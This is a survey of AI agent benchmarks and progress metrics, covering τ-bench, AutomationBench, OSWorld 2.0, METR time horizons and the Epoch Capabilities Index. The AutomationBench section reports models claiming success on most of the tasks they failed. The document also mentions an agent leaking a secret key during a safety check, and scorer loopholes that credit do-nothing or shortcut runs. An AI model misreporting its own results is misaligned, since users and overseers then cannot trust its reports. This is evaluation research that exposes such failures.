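GAIA, a benchmark that Mialon and colleagues released in 2023, has 466 questions that people find easy to understand but can't answer without looking something up, opening a file or doing a calculation. A question might ask which town in an attached spreadsheet is closest to a certain painter's birthplace, which the system has to find first. Each question has one short answer, so a program can score it regardless of the method the system used. At launch, people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%.

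Scoring only the answer doesn't show whether a system that got it wrong searched badly, misread the file or subtracted the wrong numbers. It can also give credit to a system that remembered the answer or found it on a web page where somebody had posted the solution. GAIA kept the answers to 300 of its questions private to limit this.

The best models now do very well at finding facts. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, where the same models have to change business records, it reports 41.4%, 26.9% and 18.1%. Since the models are about one point apart on the first test and 23 points apart on the second, finding information and acting on it are better treated as separate milestones.

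### Service tasks with a simulated customer

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from grading what a system says to checking whether its actions have left its environment in the intended state. τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential example of the second approach. The agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. It is given a written policy and functions for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer.

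To see how scoring works, suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a lamp from the same order, and the shop's policy allows one exchange per order.

1. Before any testing, the task's author writes down the correct changes to the database, in this case a single exchange covering both items.
2. The agent talks to the customer, and its function calls change a working copy of the database.
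3. When the conversation ends, the scorer records the final state of that copy.
4. The scorer loads a fresh copy of the original database and applies the author's changes to it, which produces the target state.
5. It compares the two states. Any difference means failure.
6. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The task scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

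An agent that exchanges the keyboard as soon as the customer mentions it can no longer exchange the lamp, so it scores 0 even if it was polite. An agent that looks up the order six times and then makes the right exchange still scores 1. One that makes the right exchange but also cancels another order scores 0, because the comparison covers the whole database.

This method requires tasks with only one correct outcome, so the customers' instructions had to be written so that the policy allowed only one. It also misses errors that don't change the outcome. If the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a change, an agent that skips this step still passes.

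In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. A successor, τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added telephone support, in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can't turn off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. That domain soon saturated, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on it. The next version, τ³-bench, has a banking domain in which the agent must find some of its tools in documents. Shepard and Salimans (2026) point out in *AutomationBench* that each task still takes place within one application.

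### One success or every success

A customer-service agent meets the same kind of request thousands of times, so τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure consistency. If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the two measures for k attempts are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the formulas, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n that took place, that include at least one success. Pass^k is the share of those groups in which every run succeeded. Testers calculate each measure for every task and then average over the tasks.

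The same runs can produce very different scores depending on the metric. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, its success rate on a single attempt is 75%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs. Only two runs failed, so any four must include a success, and pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0/70, or 100%. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four successes, so pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed, is 15/70, or 21%.

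Raising 75% to the fourth power, which gives 32%, overstates consistency on average, though it is simpler. If an agent's true success rate is 0.5 and testers run it twice, they will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives an average of 0.375, but the true chance of two successes in a row is 0.25. The formula for pass^2 counts only the case with two successes, so its average is the correct 0.25.

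Pass^k can also help show whether failures are spread evenly across tasks. In the shop domain, GPT-4o's score fell from 61% on one attempt to about 25% on pass^8. If every task had been equally hard, with a 61% chance of success each time, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A shop could give it only the kinds of request it handles reliably, if the shop could identify them beforehand.

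The same gap between single-try accuracy and consistency can appear in tests without tools. If a model answered easy questions about pictures correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. A milestone for unsupervised work should be based on consistency rather than single-try accuracy.

### Whole-computer work

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose product connects business applications. The agent must carry out one written instruction across several of 47 simulated applications, including email, calendars and sales records. In one task, a video meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent must find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary that includes both meetings' identification numbers to a team channel. The agent starts without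 a list of tools and has to search about 500 functions by keyword, with at most five results per search.

Shepard and Salimans grade only the final state and give no partial credit, because businesses don't want half-finished work. They also check that certain things did not happen, so that an agent can't pass by emailing the whole company. τ-bench doesn't need those checks, because it compares the entire database with the expected final state.

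When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best model, Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Shepard and Salimans then varied the help that models received, so readers can see which step was failing.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for functions, with the applications' own technical descriptions | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Search for functions, with Zapier's simpler descriptions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
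| Only the functions the task requires | 14.3% | 3.8% |

If choosing a tool had been the main difficulty, scores in the last row would have been far higher. Hints made a much larger difference. They named the functions to call and gave clues about the inputs, though not the values themselves, and with them small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. On simple tasks with explicit instructions, Haiku scored 97%. The models could evidently choose and call functions when told what to do, but they were much worse at finding the relevant facts and working out what the policy required. Some assumed that customer data would be in the sales system and never looked in the spreadsheet, and others handled part of a list and stopped.

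The models also tended not to detect their own failures. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. These false reports matter more to a user than the failures themselves, because a user can redo a task that an agent reports it couldn't finish.

Opus and Gemini had similar scores but solved largely different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed, and together they solved about 17% of all tasks. The models may have different strengths, but the difference could also be due to chance, because each score came from a single run and an unreliable model may solve a different set of tasks every time. A second run of Opus would show how much the set of tasks it solves changes between runs.

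By September the top score had quadrupled. OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The size of Astra's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is less certain. OpenAI lists Sol at 18.1%, but Wade Foster of Zapier put it at 28.8%, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. A different benchmark version or reasoning setting could explain the difference.

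OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on a full desktop, with 108 tasks across ordinary programs and 31 imitation websites. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, collect receipts from email, match them to bank records and find an employee number in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should say. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting.

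The scorer checks the final state of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints met, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint was met. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists both scores for several other systems.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Strict score |
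|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline subset | 72.6% | None given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's creators | 54.8% | 20.6% |

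A system's rank can depend on whether it is scored on partial credit or only on finished tasks. Sai leads Muse Spark by six points on partial credit but trails it by almost four on finished tasks. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial credit because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts the stricter score. Partial credit is better for tracking progress, and the stricter score is better for deciding whether to delegate the work, as long as the user cares about every checkpoint.

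The two scores together also show that Opus 5's failures are concentrated in some of the tasks. If it had met each of 27 checkpoints independently 68.3% of the time, it would have completed about 3 tasks in 100,000, but it completed 31 in 100.

These scores are a little old. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, which they describe in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI lists computer use among the improvements.

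### Recovering from errors

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, breaks down how five earlier models spent their effort. Each spent less than 7% of it recovering from mistakes and repairing them. That was probably too little, because the models made many mistakes. They forgot constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. A small share would be reasonable for a system that makes few mistakes, and there is no human figure for comparison because nobody measured how much time people spend on repair.

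A more direct test, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), begins each task with a failed call to a business application, an accurate error message and a job to complete. Testers can chain up to 20 of these tasks so that later ones depend on earlier ones. To prevent guessing, the test environment creates a made-up value during the run, and the scorer checks that the value has passed through the required calls to the final workspace.

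*APIFlow-Bench* criticizes single pass-or-fail scores because they can't distinguish an agent that recovered from a login error from one that never hit an error. They also can't distinguish an agent that did the whole job from one that changed the records correctly but failed to return the required result. For a milestone about recovery, testers would need to report success separately for runs in which an error occurred.

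### Credit for doing nothing

Dong and colleagues found runs that benchmarks had wrongly recorded as failures. Benchmarks can also wrongly record failures as successes, which can be worse. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues audited well-known tests of agents and found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-4o, which read the policy and talked to the customers, had passed 35%.

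An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks because the scorer compares final database states. Suppose a customer demands a refund on a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. The right outcome is an unchanged database, which is also what a do-nothing agent leaves. Such tasks should stay in the test, because refusing an insistent customer is an important part of the job, but the scorer could require the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal. At the least, testers should publish a do-nothing agent's score beside the others, as a floor.

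Zhu and colleagues estimated that flaws in tasks and scoring could make results on the benchmarks they audited wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. They turned their findings into a checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

Later benchmarks avoid the flaw in other ways. In τ²-bench's telephone domain, each task starts with a fault, so an agent that does nothing fails. According to *Occamy-1.0*, version 1.0.6 of AutomationBench gives no credit for conditions that a model meets by doing nothing. Before OSWorld 2.0 was released, people and coding agents searched it for shortcuts. In one type of loophole, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the scorer checks only the stops, so a driving route would pass.

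None of these repairs catches harm that the scorer doesn't check for. In a separate safety check on OSWorld 2.0, an agent published a software project as asked, including a file that contained a secret access key. Checkpoints that tested only whether the project was published would have recorded a success.

### The model or the system

Even when a score is correct, people can disagree about whether to credit the model or its tools. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the model alone wouldn't predict how the product performs.

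Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a better harness raises a model's score, the model seems to have become more intelligent, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The researchers want testers to decide case by case which tools to allow and, at a minimum, to give the same tools to the people in the human baseline.

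Whether the calculator comparison counts against testing whole systems depends on what the test is meant to measure. An employer who needs the accounts balanced should test a bookkeeper with a calculator, while a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can multiply should take it away. It is a mistake to test someone with a calculator and report the result as evidence that they can multiply without one.

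The harness can change scores substantially. ARC Prize found that Astra's puzzle score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different adapter. On OSWorld 2.0, letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its strict score from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score barely changed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds typed system commands to mouse and keyboard actions, while the official baselines rely mostly on mouse and keyboard alone, so their results on the benchmark aren't directly comparable. It also uses the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to act as the agent, simulate the user and do the scoring that requires judgement.

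Safety scores also depend on the harness. In OpenAI's internal test of harmful behaviour during computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra's was 2.4%. With a safeguard that reviews actions and can block them, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, so Astra's advantage shrank from nearly 20 percentage points to 2.5. The rates without the safeguard are a better measure of the models themselves, while the rates with it better reflect what a customer using the safeguard would experience.

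Published rankings often can't separate the effect of the model from that of its harness. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores programming agents and names each model with its harness. Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code leads with 70, and Astra in OpenAI's Codex has 67. Both the model and the harness differ, so the three-point gap could come from either.

To separate the effects of the model and the harness, testers can run every model in every harness. Chen and colleagues did this with two models, Qwen and DeepSeek, in their experiments on goal-directed conversation. In bargaining, switching from ordinary chat with reasoning to the tool format raised Qwen's average margin from 0.51 to 0.73 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.51. Qwen did better in both formats, which supports attributing its lead to the model. Both models did better with the tool format, which supports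 attributing that gain to the harness, and DeepSeek with the tool format matched Qwen in ordinary chat. In the charity task, DeepSeek raised slightly more than Qwen in ordinary chat without reasoning ($0.66 against $0.63), though the difference was within the variation between repeats. With the tool format, Qwen raised more ($0.76 against $0.69). Testing in only one format would not have shown that the ranking depended on the format.

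## Task length and combined indices as scales of progress

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but these scores aren't directly comparable because each depends on how hard the test's tasks are. Both tests will also saturate eventually, so researchers need a scale that outlasts any single test to follow progress over several years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index.

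### From pass or fail to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

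To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it counts as a four-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeded if the agent reached a human level. For the eight-hour research tasks, that threshold was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

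The last step fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate:

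horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The slope means that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.6. (In the formulas, which use natural logarithms, β is then 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87.) The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or about 1.39, at 80%. To raise them by 1.39, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 8 / 5, or 1.6 hours. The same curve gives these chances of success:

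| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The agent therefore still fails one in seven of the one-hour tasks. The factor of five is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the time horizon for the length of time an agent can work alone. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

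A 50% success rate can also average together tasks that a model always completes and tasks of similar length that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^k score on these tasks would therefore stay at about a third or higher, however many consecutive successes the testers required.

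### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release dates and found that the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240).

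They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4, although o1's failures came on harder tasks.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these six (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

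| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |

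Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The trend since 2019 had a doubling time of about 196 days under both versions, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the versions share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, and METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

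Within months, the new suite was too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite was nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

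The November 2026 update uses new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the old doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but the gap is nearly fourfold, and METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction.

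Models did worse when the work needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. This may be partly because developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check the result. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Still, a milestone based on the 27-hour figure should be limited to software tasks with checkable answers, and designing a useful evaluation should be a separate milestone, which no model in the study reached.

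### Sources of error

The earliest estimates depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which that year's leading models were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve averaged out these results and put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. The topics of the tasks were also public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

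The post also showed that a model's overall accuracy and an assumed slope were enough to reproduce nearly the same trend. The time horizon may therefore contain little more information than a percentage score, but its unit is more meaningful, and it allows comparisons between models too far apart for one percentage scale. A METR employee replied that many other curves would also produce the exponential trend, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of a logistic curve.

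Time Horizon 1.1 has more long tasks, but METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 that take at least eight hours, and the rest have estimated times. By METR's calculation, 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent models' time horizons by 10% to 15%.

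The shape of the curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops below 50% at a longer task length.

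The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the publicly available ones cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Human completion times depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio applied generally, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take an experienced maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. Agents' success on these problems matched what the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new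 hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raised horizons by 28% to 47% but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the rate. Giving harder tasks to stronger people would cause such an error, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done this.

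### Other success rates and other kinds of work

The 80% horizon seems a better guide than the 50% horizon to what someone can delegate, but researchers disagree far more about how long it is. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double its estimate. But Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The 80% horizon for the agent in the worked example could therefore be anywhere from 10 minutes to 3.2 hours.

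Variation in difficulty can lower an agent's average success rate. For example, an agent might have an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty. If its log-odds of success are 2 higher on half of the tasks and 2 lower on the other half, its chance is 97% on the easier half and 35% on the harder half, for an average of 66%. It would need shorter tasks to average 80%. The size of the correction depends on how much difficulty varies, which is hard to measure because human times are noisy.

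Nobody has a usable estimate of the 99% horizon. The curve in the worked example would put it at 2.4 minutes, but only by extrapolation. METR says a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, in a list of limitations published in January 2026 by one of the original paper's main authors. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

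According to the same list, horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where models perceive the screen poorly. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, didn't correlate with success at all, for reasons the author doesn't know.

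*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and found it useful for comparing models. It cautions that the resulting horizons summarize performance on one benchmark and aren't universal constants of a model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam also reports much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google.

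METR's main defence is that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so comparing models tends to cancel part of the error. A milestone such as "the horizon has grown at least tenfold since model X" is therefore safer to claim than "the horizon has reached eight hours". A developer who wants to make the second claim could require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above eight hours. Opus 4.6, with an estimate of 12 hours and a lower end of 5.3 hours, would not have qualified.

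### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

On METR's chart, equal distances represent equal multipliers, so growth from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These two increases are equal steps in ability only if tasks get harder for AI at the same rate over both ranges. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

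METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can't go down but may be steep in some places and flat in others. All the systems share the same curve. In their more detailed model, each task's difficulty can be above or below the curve, and related tasks can be unusually hard or easy together.

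To test the models on data that hadn't been used to fit them, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both of their models predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

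The fitted curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

As a hypothetical example, if each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.6, the model needs a log-odds gain of 2.0 to raise its horizon tenfold (3.3 doublings). That gain would lift its success on a given task from 50% to 88%. If each doubling lowers the log-odds by only 0.15, a gain of 0.5 is enough, which would lift success from 50% to 62%. METR's chart would show the same tenfold increase in both cases.

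The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell so much in Time Horizon 1.1, by 35% and 57%. Both versions had horizons within this range, where difficulty barely changes with task length, so a small difference in measured success can change the estimated horizon a lot. Lowering these early estimates made later growth look faster.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's ability in log-odds, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the logarithms of METR's horizons matched these abilities almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with partly mislabelled units. It supports the claim that ability on these tasks has risen steadily since 2019, but gives weaker support to the claim that task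 length doubled steadily throughout, because on a more accurate time scale models would cross the range from 2 to 30 minutes unusually fast.

For the strongest systems in the data, with horizons of hours, the straight line and the flexible curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is no reason to dismiss growth from one hour to several. However, no task in this suite takes longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line after that. The horizon could rise sharply after a small improvement if another flat stretch begins at 40 hours, or stall while models continue to improve if difficulty rises steeply there. METR's newer tasks need the same check before anyone treats a doubling from 27 hours as equal to a doubling from one hour.

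The analysis also found that repeated runs on the same task add less information than independent runs would. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the straight-line model predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less evidence than single runs on eight different tasks, so testers who want a more precise horizon would do better to spend their money on new tasks.

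### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the difficulty of each test from how well models do on it, rather than from how long it takes humans. Epoch AI calculates the index from scores on 41 benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models score poorly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, but a computer can solve for both at once, much as chess ratings are calculated from games between players whose own ratings are uncertain.

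Epoch AI's formula is closely related to METR's:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m (its ECI), and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It varies by benchmark, whereas the slope in METR's formula varies by agent.

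For example, Epoch AI puts both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles at a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its log-odds are 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37 on WeirdML and 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97 on ARC-AGI, which give expected scores of 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar ability, but improving models reach its top scores sooner.

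The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, so a ten-point gain is half the distance between them. The scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

### How the index outlasts its tests

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The index continues because the lifetimes of different benchmarks overlap. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and three models take them as follows:

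| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | Not tested |
| B | 82% | 18% |
| C | Not tested | 62% |

A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared through B, which took both tests. B's score of 82% on the old test corresponds to log-odds of 1.5, and dividing by the slope puts B 15 points above that test's difficulty. B's 18% on the new test puts it 15 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test is 30 points harder. A is 5 points below the old test and C is 5 points above the new one, so C is 40 points above A. The scale still works if the old test saturates, because the new test has already replaced it.

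Epoch AI doesn't know the slopes in advance, so it estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties, and gives each model a 90% interval. This requires many models with informative scores, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also use the scale to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

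The method still depends on a supply of hard new tests. If the best models scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, they would fail the inclusion rule, and the index would saturate as well. If only a few models have taken both the old and new tests, an error in their scores would misplace the older tests and models relative to the newer ones.

Because capability and difficulty share a scale, Epoch AI can also convert an ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark. These scores make a milestone such as "reaches an ECI of 160" more useful, because they show what a model can do, which the index value alone does not. Testers can also check each score directly.

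### What the index hides

Two models can have the same ECI even if one is much better at the task a user needs. For example, one model might score 50% on both a programming benchmark and a chart-reading benchmark, while another scores 80% on programming and 20% on chart reading. If both benchmarks have the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1, the second model's scores put it 14 points above that difficulty in programming and 14 points below it in chart reading. If the benchmarks are also equally noisy, the fit gives both models the same ECI and treats the second model's uneven results as noise.

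An ability has no effect on the index if no benchmark measures it, and hardly any effect if every model fails at it. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, so adding a test of it would not have changed the two models' order.

The mix of benchmarks also affects whether progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures of progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a version of WeirdML without external tools. Developers have focused their training on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general. However, it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which makes a change of pace on that benchmark hard to detect.

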